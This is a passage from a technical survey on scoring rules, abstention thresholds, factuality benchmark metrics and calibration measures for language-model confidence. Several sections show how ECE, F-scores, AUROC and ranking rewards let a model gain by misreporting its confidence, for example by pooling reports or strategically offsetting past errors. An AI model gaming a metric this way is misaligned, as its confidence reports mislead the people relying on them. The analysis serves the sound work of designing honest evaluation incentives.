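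A more lenient limit causes the opposite problem. With a limit of 0.3 on the squared error, any report between 0.452 and 0.548 passes whether the answer is right or wrong, so reporting 0.5 on every question gets a perfect grade. Honest reports are among the best only when the limit is exactly 0.25, because passing then depends only on whether the report was on the correct side of 0.5.

### Averaging over thresholds

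Testing a belief against many thresholds narrows down its value, whereas a single threshold gives little information about it. Testing at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 sorts beliefs into four ranges. Drawing the threshold at random for each question makes the average score strictly proper.

To see this, multiply the penalty scheme by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then simply p − t. Let the model state a confidence r, draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, and count the question as answered if t is below r. Averaged over t, a right answer earns

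∫₀ʳ (1 − t) dt = r − r²/2 = ½[1 − (1 − r)²],

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀ʳ t dt = −½r².

These scores are exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues use in training, which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. If a model believes its answer has a 0.75 chance of being right, it scores 0.281 on average by reporting 0.75, and 0.25 by reporting either 0.5 or 1. The honest report scores higher because the model then answers at exactly the thresholds where answering gains points on average. If it reports 1, it also answers at thresholds between 0.75 and 1, where it loses points on average. If it reports 0.5, it doesn't answer at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.75, where it would gain points on average.

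Other proper scores come from drawing the thresholds unevenly. If f(t) is the density of thresholds, differentiating the two integrals gives S₁′(r) = f(r)(1 − r) and S₀′(r) = −f(r)r. This is the slope identity with f in place of w, so a proper score's weight at 0.3 measures how often thresholds near 0.3 are drawn. Tan and colleagues' quizzes rest on the same view of proper scores, which Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits to Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016).

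The scale matters once an evaluator averages over thresholds. In the original version, where a right answer always earns 1, the same uniform draw gives r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. This score is also strictly proper, but a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.49 in the version above. Anyone who averages results at several thresholds for a leaderboard therefore has to state which version they used, because the strictest threshold dominates the average in the original one.

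### Ratios whose denominator the model controls

Many factuality benchmarks divide the number of right answers by a quantity that depends on how many questions the model attempts, instead of using a stated penalty. Let N be the number of questions, A the number attempted and C the number right.

The simplest such ratio is accuracy over attempted questions, C/A. Its expected value is the model's average belief over the questions it chooses to answer, so answering another question raises the expected ratio only if the model's belief on that question is above the current average. With beliefs of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, answering only the first question gives 0.95, answering the first two gives 0.875, and answering all three gives 0.783. The best strategy is to answer only the question the model is surest of.

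The F-score is meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of C/N and C/A, which simplifies to

F = 2C/(N + A).

Attempting one more question adds p to the expected number right and 1 to the denominator. The score rises if 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1) is greater than 2C/(N + A), which reduces to

p > C/(N + A) = F/2.

A model should therefore answer whenever its belief is above half its F-score. At an F-score of 0.6, the threshold is 0.3, the same as a stated penalty of 0.43 would set. The threshold can't exceed 0.5 because F can't exceed 1. It also falls as the model gets worse, so the least knowledgeable models have the lowest threshold for guessing.

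*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a third ratio, the *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, which is the lowest possible, so attempting a question cannot improve it.

The table applies these grades to one model with honest beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Only its line for answering changes.

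| Answers above | Answered | C/N | C/A | F-score | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.27 | 73% | 46% | 63% | 0.54 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1% |

Accuracy is highest when the model answers every question. The F-score is highest when the model answers only above a confidence threshold of 0.27, and right minus wrong is highest at a threshold of 0.5. The other two ratios keep improving as the model answers fewer questions. The F-score doesn't distinguish a model that guesses at every question from one that answers only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

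### What current benchmarks use

SimpleQA's designers intended an F-score, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as the harmonic mean given above, but developers often publish plain accuracy. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, still applies the F-score to SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal". Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page removes the choice to abstain by telling the model that the task is a guessing game without penalties and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know".

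*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses accuracy as the main metric for its 2,104 questions on factual recall and also reports three other metrics. Some models rank differently depending on the metric.

| Model | Accuracy | Right among attempted | Not attempted | F-score | Best line for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 77.0 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7 | 0.30 |
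| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 16.9 | 0.08 |

The last column is half the F-score. o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5 but a lower F-score. If GPT-5 had answered the questions it skipped, getting more than 30% of them right would have raised its F-score, and getting any right would have raised its accuracy. For Grok 4 Fast, abstaining helps the F-score only on questions where its belief that its answer is correct is below about 0.08, so for weak models the F-score is close to accuracy.

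The main score in AA-Omniscience is closer to a stated penalty. It is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total of 6,000 questions and multiplied by 100. Partly right answers count as zero. For every model, answering therefore raises the expected score whenever a right answer is more likely than a wrong one. The prompt says that abstaining is better than answering wrongly but gives no numbers. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no model came close to always abstaining, as the lowest attempt rate was 42%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got more questions right (39% against 36%) but gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right.

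### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A penalty stated in the prompt can only work if the model weighs it against its confidence that its answer is correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still too little. At 0.75 and 0.9, they all scored less than the zero they would have received for never answering.

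The experiment also added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

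For all four models, a developer would reject the safeguard if judging it by accuracy but adopt it if judging it by the penalised score.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less response to the stakes. When they varied the penalty for errors, several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty was so high that they should have abstained on most questions.

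Moon shows that a high abstention rate can also be misleading. The study covers 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their training. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, so the high rate came from the wording rather than the threshold.

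A constant abstention rate of 91% could still be correct if the models believed that nearly all their answers were probably wrong. Moon checked this by having them answer every question and estimating the probability that each answer was right from the model's own judgement, recalibrated on labelled questions. Answering only when that estimate was above 0.5 covered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The models had therefore abstained on many questions where answering would have raised their expected score. Without the added line, models also declined up to 40% of their questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed belief.

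In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where a model that ignores the threshold scores 0 and one that follows the rule exactly scores 1. A model that responded gradually around the right thresholds could score only 0.22, but the models were far below that too.

Despite these failures, abstention is related to confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three large open models multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. Confidence measured beforehand predicted abstention far better than question difficulty or topic did. The researchers also directly strengthened or weakened Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signals, and the model abstained less or more accordingly.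 The models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but by Moon's account, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, one of which is right, the most likely option always has a probability of at least 25%, so GPT-4o should have answered every question. The threshold the models apply to their confidence is therefore only loosely tied to the one in the prompt.

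*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on questions that had no answer. In ten open models, components in earlier layers built up a tendency to answer, and components in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly. The models still leaned toward answering 27% of these questions. A small classifier that read the same components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

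### Training a model to abstain

If stating a penalty in the prompt has little effect on a model that wasn't trained with it, a developer can use the penalty as the training reward. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B this way on 504 trivia questions. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, where t is the confidence threshold. They trained at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, then tested on 2,000 other questions at 0.65 and 0.85. In a control run, the prompts stated the same three training thresholds, but the reward always used 0.75.

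They compared this with two methods that left the answers unchanged and chose which ones to show. A filter showed an answer if the original model's recalibrated confidence in it was above t. A trained selector did the same with a better estimate, which came from a second copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right.

| Method | Average score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
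|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reward with the stated threshold | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Reward with a fixed 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Filter on the original estimate | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Training with a penalty clearly taught the model to abstain, but it is unclear whether the model learned to respond to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points under either reward, and the difference between the two rewards varied in sign across three training runs.

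One reason is that the training algorithm compares each response's reward with the mean for its group. Suppose it samples four answers to a question, two right and two wrong. The right and wrong answers earn 0.4 and −0.6 at t = 0.6, and 0.1 and −0.9 at t = 0.9. Subtracting the group's mean gives +0.5 and −0.5 in both cases. The threshold cancels whenever all the responses in a group are answers, so the model can learn about it only from groups in which some responses abstain. Terven and colleagues point out this cancellation but do not claim that it caused the differences between their runs.

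Moon avoided sampling by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on worked decisions in which the target response gave an answer only when a calibrated estimate was above the threshold. A model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a lower threshold it had not seen. After training at four thresholds, the model answered more often at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when it was also asked to keep replies to a few words, it answered 93% of the time at 0.75. Fixed stakes may be easier to learn. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models each trained for a single penalty did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside.

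The selector did best in Terven and colleagues' comparison, and its training objective was the negative log score. It learned a probability from a sum of strictly proper scores, and only afterwards was that probability compared with the threshold t. Its advantage over the filter held in all three training runs. But this method depends on the probability being accurate. On a second set of questions, drawn from Google searches, the selector was overconfident at both thresholds and averaged −0.012. Every other method did worse, so never answering would have beaten them all. Moon found the same weakness in an outside threshold. When calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another at t = 0.75, it also scored below a model that always abstains.

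## Calibration error and ranking measures over a whole set

An evaluator can compute accuracy or a Brier score for one question and then average over many. The expected calibration error (ECE) and the ranking measure AUROC describe a set of reports, so they have no useful value for a single question. A model can get an ECE near zero while reporting the same confidence for every question, and its AUROC can be the highest possible even when its confidence values are far from its beliefs.

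### Why a constant report lowers the ECE

If the earlier network, with 50 questions at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, reports those beliefs, its expected ECE is about 0.044, because the share of right answers in each group differs from the true rate by chance. If it reports 0.75 on everything, its expected ECE is about 0.032, because an excess of right answers in one group can offset a shortfall in the other. But the honest reports get the better Brier score, −0.165 against −0.1875.

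Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that replacing every report with the average report never raises the ECE, whatever the outcomes. They prove the same for the other calibration measures known at the time. The ECE times the number of items is the sum over bins of |Σ(r − x)|, where r is an item's report and x is its outcome. Giving every item the average report puts them all in one bin, which leaves a single |Σ(r − x)| for the whole set. This can't exceed the sum over the original bins, because the absolute value of a total is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its parts.

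Using more bins makes honest reports look less calibrated. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that when an honest reporter's n items are spread over m bins, chance produces an error of order √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for the constant report. Without binning, the honest reporter's error may not shrink at all as n grows. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the beliefs are spread between 1/3 and 2/3 and no two are equal. Each honest report is then compared only with its own outcome of 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3 however many items there are. Reporting 0.51 for every item is slightly miscalibrated but gives a much lower ECE.

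Developers who train language models toward a low ECE have avoided this collapse by giving each item its own target. *GrACE* (2025) trains each confidence toward the share of correct answers in its bin and calls this equivalent to minimising the ECE. The two are not fully equivalent, because a model that hits every target has an ECE of zero, but so does one that misses the targets and reports the overall success rate for every item. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the ECE with the squared distance between the model's probabilities for four options and a set of estimated probabilities.

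### Cancelling past errors

A forecaster who learns each outcome before the next report can do better still. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in three equal blocks, such as 100 coin flips, then 100 certain failures, then 100 certain successes. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 in the first block, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. The last two blocks add no error, but the number of successes among the coin flips typically differs from 50 by about 4, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. With T items, this sampling error is of order 1/√T.

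Now suppose 54 of the coin flips succeed. A strategic forecaster reports 0.5 on eight of the certain failures and 0 on the other 92. Of the 108 items reported at 0.5, 54 succeeded, so the ECE is zero. If only 46 coin flips had succeeded, the forecaster would have reported 0.5 on eight certain successes instead. The later blocks are long enough to offset any coin-flip result, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is always zero. Under the Brier score, each of the eight false reports would incur a penalty of 0.25.

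The forecaster has the same belief, 0, about all 100 certain failures, but reports 0.5 for some and 0 for others depending on what came before. This distortion is therefore not a monotone transform of the beliefs, unlike the shading that a curved utility produces for independent items. Relabelling the reports can't undo it, because the reports of 0.5 include both coin flips and certain failures. If the set also contained items with an honest report of 0.3, some certain failures would rank above them.

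The strategy requires feedback between answers. A model that answers a whole benchmark before it receives any results can't use the strategy, but an agent that forecasts events over several months could.

### What makes a calibration measure truthful

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of these incentives in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. Their forecaster knows the joint distribution of all the outcomes and sees each outcome before making the next report. A calibration measure is *truthful* if, for every such distribution, the forecaster minimizes expected error by reporting each outcome's probability given the earlier outcomes. It is approximately truthful, or (α, β)-truthful, if the expected error of this honest reporting is at most α times the lowest achievable expected error, plus β.

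Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that is always zero is truthful. A useful measure must also be *complete*, meaning that the average error of calibrated reports goes to zero as the set grows, and *sound*, meaning that the error of miscalibrated reports does not. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete. Someone who reports 0.5 for fair coin flips is perfectly calibrated, yet their average squared error stays at 0.25.

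In their survey, every existing measure failed at least one of these tests. The table gives the average error per item on the sequences they used to show the failures.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Does not shrink with T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error and three similar measures | Order 1/√T | 0 |
| U-calibration | Order 1/√T | Order 1/T |

*Smooth calibration error* replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the report. It is the largest value of Σ f(r)(x − r) over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that it can favor strategic reports over honest ones on ordinary sequences, not only contrived ones. For any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, honest reports have an average error of at least order 1/√T, while a strategic algorithm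 can reduce it to about 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

To fix this, Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the items, keeping each with probability one half, and average over all subsets. A forecaster can still balance the full record, but each balancing item has a one-half chance of being dropped, so some error remains. They prove that the honest forecaster's expected *subsampled smooth calibration error* is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable one, for every joint distribution. The measure is also complete and sound. The guarantee still allows a strategic forecaster to lower its expected error by up to that constant factor.

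### Hedging under U-calibration

*U-calibration* evaluates forecasts by their consequences for people who act on them. For a given proper score, the forecaster's regret is the extra loss compared with the best constant report in hindsight. U-calibration takes the largest regret over all bounded proper scores, so it limits the regret of anyone who trusts the forecasts, whatever decision they face.

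Honest reports have the lowest expected loss under any single proper score. But under U-calibration, the score is chosen after the outcomes are known, which rewards hedging. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) gives an example in which half the events have a probability of 0.2 and half have a probability of 0.8, and the forecaster does better to report 0.4 and 0.6 instead.

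Suppose there are 100 events of each kind and 24 of the unlikely ones happen. Someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.21 would not act on any of those 100 after an honest report of 0.2, and would regret it because acting on them all would have brought a gain. After a report of 0.4, the same person would act without regret. Someone whose threshold is just above 0.4 would not act, and would regret it only if more than 40 of the 100 events happened. Honest reports cause some regret in about 69% of such runs and the hedged ones in about 3 in 10,000, even though a report of 0.4 is badly miscalibrated for events that happen 20% of the time.

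Random selection does not remove this incentive. Qiao and Zhao therefore propose *step calibration error*, the largest value of |Σ(x − r)| over all items reported at or below some threshold. In the example, the report of 0.4 accumulates an error of about 20 over the first 100 events, so hedging no longer helps. With random selection added, honest reports give an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible when the outcomes are independent. For dependent outcomes, the guarantee requires small random noise of size c in each true probability, the factor becomes √log(1/c), and the bound gains a small additive term. Qiao and Zhao prove that without such noise, no complete measure can both limit every decision-maker's regret and be even roughly truthful.

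### An exactly truthful measure

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster makes all the reports before receiving any outcome and the outcomes are independent. The measure of Hartline and colleagues, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, works as follows:

1. Draw a cut-off q uniformly between 0 and 1, and split the items into those reported below q and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up r − x and square the total.
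3. Add the two squares, divide by T², and average over all values of q.

The proof uses the fact that variances of independent outcomes add. For honest reports, the expected squared total in a bin is the variance of its number of successes, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over its items. Adding the bins gives Σp(1 − p) for the whole set, however the reports divide it into bins. Any other reports give the same sum plus the squared bias in each bin, which cannot be negative. The argument fails for ordinary squared ECE because it divides each bin's square by the bin's size, so a forecaster can gain by moving items between bins.

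For the 50 questions at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, honest reports have an expected error of 16.5/10,000, or 0.00165. If the network swaps the two reports, its overestimates and underestimates cancel over the whole set, but a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 separates them, which raises the expected error to about 0.015. A constant report of 0.75 has the same expected error as honest reports because its bias over these exact 100 questions is zero. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best when the questions are a random sample. If each question is equally likely to come from either group, the constant report's expected error rises to 0.001875.

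Those two figures are the squared errors that give the Brier scores of −0.165 and −0.1875, each divided by 100. The same calculation shows that for any calibrated model and a random sample, the expected value of this measure is the mean squared error divided by T, so it ranks calibrated models exactly as the Brier score does. A developer who wants honest reports could use the Brier score and get the same incentive without the factor of 1/T.

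The guarantee can fail when outcomes are correlated. For example, if two questions depend on the same fact and the model's belief in each is 0.75, honest reports have an expected error of 0.75 before the division by T². Reporting 1 for one question and 0.5 for the other lowers this to 0.625, because separate bins leave out part of the shared variance.

### When the model also chooses the answer

Lu and colleagues extend the result to questions with several possible outcomes. Their theorem covers the probability of each class, or any other quantity that is an average over the outcomes. Honest reports minimise the expected error for any set of independent items, provided that the measure squares the total error in each bin without dividing by the bin's size and that the binning does not depend on the outcomes.

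Confidence in a chosen answer needs a further correction, because the model can change which answer it is rating. In one counterexample, the model assigns one option a probability of 0.5. Honest reports on n such questions have an expected error of 0.25/n. With ten options, the model can instead choose one with a probability of 0.1 and report a confidence of 0.1, which lowers the expected error to 0.09/n. Training on the Brier score alone also rewards deliberately choosing a less likely answer in this way.

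The correction adds 1/n times the share of wrong answers to the error. If a model chooses answers that it believes have probability p of being correct, and reports p, its expected error is then (1 − p²)/n. This falls as p rises, so the model always does better by choosing the answer it thinks is more likely to be correct. The extra point in the reward used by Damani and colleagues has the same effect.

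Lu and colleagues tested the measures on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They first rescaled each network's probabilities to improve calibration. The table gives the rank correlation between the share of images misclassified and the calibration error, across many training checkpoints of one network design. A value near 1 means more accurate checkpoints also have lower calibration errors.

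| Calibration measure | 2,000 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE of the confidence | 0.97 | −0.28 |
| Corrected confidence error | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Truthful error for every class | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Changing the number of bins reverses the ranking of the checkpoints under the ordinary ECE, but never under the corrected confidence error. With five bins, however, the corrected error follows accuracy only weakly, so the choice of bins still matters even when the measure is truthful. Lu and colleagues also warn that their ranking guarantees assume nearly calibrated models, which many post-trained language models are not.

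### Why sequential measures fall just short

Hartline and colleagues left open whether an exactly truthful measure exists for reports made one after another. Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even when the outcomes are independent.

Their simplest argument assumes that the order of the items does not affect the measure. Suppose n coin flips are followed by n certain successes. All n flips fail with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An honest forecaster's record then contains n reports of 0.5 that all failed and n reports of 1 that all succeeded, which looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who instead keeps reporting 0.5 on the certain successes ends with 2n reports of 0.5, half of which succeeded, and this record looks perfectly calibrated. If this forecaster reports honestly in every other case, the two have the same error in those cases,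 so the dishonest strategy has a lower expected error overall. The full proof removes the assumption about order.

With 50 coin flips, that case has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The positive result shows that a measure can make the gain tiny. For any ε between 0 and 1, Gokul and colleagues construct a complete and sound measure under which the honest forecaster's expected error is at most 1 + exp(−Ω(T^(1−ε))) times that of any strategy, where Ω hides a constant factor. This bound also holds for dependent outcomes.

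The construction subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, sets negative results to zero, and adds a small multiple of the mean squared error. Honest forecasters' calibration error rarely exceeds the allowance, so they have little error to reduce by changing their reports. The allowance is T^(−a), where T is the number of items and a is a chosen value below 1/2, and it can be large in practice. With a = 1/4 and 10,000 items, it is 0.1, so when the smooth calibration error is below 0.1, only the squared-error term rewards accuracy.

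### AUROC depends only on order

AUROC compares the confidence of each right answer with that of each wrong answer, counting a tie as half, so applying a strictly increasing function to the reports doesn't change it. In the example below, the second column of reports is 0.9 + r/10.

| Outcome | Honest report | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.96 |
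| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.92 |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order in both columns, so AUROC is 0.75 for both, but the Brier score falls from −0.175 to −0.447. AUROC is therefore unsuitable where a system has to treat the confidence as a probability, as *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) points out. Merging different reports can change AUROC, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) notes. For example, if the two middle items both get 0.65, AUROC rises to 0.875 on these outcomes.

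For independent items, expected AUROC is highest when a higher belief always gets a higher report. Honest reports meet this condition, as do the exponential curve's shaded reports and any others that keep beliefs in strict order. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that a model gives higher reports to answers that are more likely to be correct, but not that answers reported at 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

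### Choosing a headline metric

A leaderboard that pairs accuracy with ECE does not discourage a model from reporting the same confidence on every question. ECE can also improve when the confidence reports don't, since, as Ma and colleagues note, it may fall simply because accuracy rises during training. A model that always reports 0.95 has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues also report the error from overconfident bins alone, but in this example that figure falls by the same amount.

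Some developers combine the two kinds of measure. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tunes its estimators on

0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE),

and *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses the same formula to choose checkpoints, partly to discourage collapse onto a narrow range of confidences. On a very large set with an unbinned ECE, only honest reports maximise both parts: AUROC requires the right order, and calibration then fixes each value. On a finite set the ECE part still favours pooling, and the weights let a gain of 0.1 in AUROC make up for a loss of 0.15 in ECE.

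The average Brier score is a safer main metric because it rewards both separation and calibration without requiring weights or bins. ECE and AUROC are more useful as secondary metrics, to show whether a poor Brier score comes from poor calibration or poor separation.

### Training on a ranking

Two groups have trained language models directly on ranking statistics for *selective prediction*, in which a system keeps its most confident answers and passes the rest to a person. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, base their reward on the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they sort N answers by confidence, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average the N rates. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model can rank its answers perfectly while its confidence is badly calibrated. Tan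 and colleagues note that this reward is not a proper score.

In training, each answer has a weight that rises with its confidence rank in the batch. A right answer gains that weight, and a wrong answer loses it. With four answers, the weights run from 0.25 for the least confident to 2.08 for the most confident. The expected batch total is highest when ranking the answers by confidence matches ranking them by p, the model's belief that an answer is right. But the reward for each answer depends only on its own result, and averages 2p − 1 times its weight. An answer with p above 0.5 therefore gains by moving to the top of the ranking, and one with p below 0.5 gains by moving to the bottom. If training follows this incentive fully, the reported confidences cluster at the two extremes and no longer rank the answers within each group.

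Experimental results conflict on how much this matters. Luo and colleagues report a substantially better trade-off between errors and coverage with the ranking reward than with the Brier-based reward of Damani and colleagues. But Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, trained with both rewards on mathematics and found that the ranking reward gave a higher, and so worse, AURC. It was 21.7% against 19.3% on mathematics and 51.0% against 38.7% on other subjects.

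Their own method, CARE, finds the confidence threshold τ that keeps the most answers in the batch while holding errors to a chosen rate. A right answer then earns |r − τ|ᵏ if its reported confidence r is above τ and loses that amount if r is below τ. For a wrong answer, the signs are reversed. CARE repeats this for several error rates. With τ fixed, the expected reward again has the factor 2p − 1, so this part alone also favours reports of 0 or 1.

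CARE adds two rewards for variety, one for using the whole range from 0 to 1 and one for values that few other answers share. If these rewards kept the reports evenly spread, the best report would be the answer's percentile. A report of 0.8 would then mean that the model is more confident in this answer than in 80% of the others. Evenly spread reports average 0.5, so for a model that is right 73% of the time, the ECE would be at least 0.23.

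CARE training produces confidence reports that rank answers much better than Brier training does. On mathematics, the model trained with CARE could answer 42.4% of questions with at most 5% of those answers wrong, compared with 0.8% for the model trained with the Brier reward of Damani and colleagues. Both models had an overall accuracy of 73.1%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute this gap to the Brier reward pushing confidence to 0 or 1. Each single outcome does push confidence that way, but the average reward is still highest when the model reports its actual belief. A likelier cause is that the model gives many answers the same confidence. If half its answers get its top confidence value and 6% of those are wrong, no threshold keeps errors within 5%.

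## Preventing the distortion or undoing it

A developer who controls the aggregate can often change it, for example by dropping group normalisation or replacing an ordinary calibration error with a truthful one. But sometimes the aggregate has to stay because it serves another purpose, such as exploration. In that case, the developer can correct the reports afterwards, or change the score or the grading procedure so that reporting honestly is the best strategy again.

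### Inverting a known map

If the reporting map is strictly increasing, each report corresponds to exactly one belief, which anyone who knows the map can recover. Under the log score and exponential utility, the odds of the belief are the reported odds to the power 1 + α, so at α = 1 a report of 0.75 means a belief of 0.9. For the Brier score, the equation logit p = logit r + α(2r − 1) gives the belief p directly from the report r. Chambers and colleagues derive a similar formula for power curves with positive scores, in which the odds of the belief are the odds of the report times (S₁/S₀)^η, where η measures the curvature.

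The correction is accurate only if the assumed value of α is. If α is really 2, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.675 under the log score, and a reader who assumes α = 1 recovers 0.81. Strong shading also magnifies small errors in the report. Under the Brier score at α = 20, reports of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.56 correspond to beliefs of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.93, so an error of one percentage point in the report changes the recovered belief by three to five points.

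Chambers and colleagues show how to elicit a person's belief together with an unknown α. The person states both, and the experimenter flips a coin to choose between the scores 1 − ⅓(r − x)² and 1 − ⅔(r − x)². The experimenter works out the best report for the stated α and belief under the chosen score, and pays the person for that report. Only a truthful statement gives the best report under both scores.

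A developer could use the same idea by training a model twice, with the Brier score at its normal size and at double size. Suppose the two versions report 0.82 and 0.76 on the same question. If their beliefs are equal, then

logit 0.82 + 0.64α = logit 0.76 + 1.04α,

which gives α = 0.91 and a belief of 0.89. The true values behind these rounded reports are 1 and 0.9.

Inverting a report to recover the model's belief fails when different beliefs produce the same report. If only the worst half of the scores counts, a report of 0.5 can come from any belief from 0.25 to 0.75. Correlation between items can also make a report ambiguous. Under the log score at α = 1, a report of 0.675 corresponds to a belief of 0.9 for an item in a pair that succeeds or fails together, but 0.81 for an independent item.

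### Focal loss, a tested inverse

The best-tested inverse comes from image classifiers. In 2017 Lin and colleagues introduced *focal loss*, which multiplies the log loss by (1 − r)^γ, where r is the probability given to the true class. The multiplier gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with high confidence, which helps when some classes are rare. But it depends on both the report and the outcome, so the loss is no longer proper. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved this for every γ above 0 and found the inverse in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*.

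For two classes, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = r/(1 − r) × φ(1 − r)/φ(r), where φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

Under focal loss with γ = 2, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.69. With two classes, the best report always understates the likelier one, unless the belief is 0.5 or certain. With many classes, it can also overstate the likeliest one when no class has a high probability. Inverting this mapping from belief to report recovers the belief without extra data and never changes which class ranks first. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has no such inverse.

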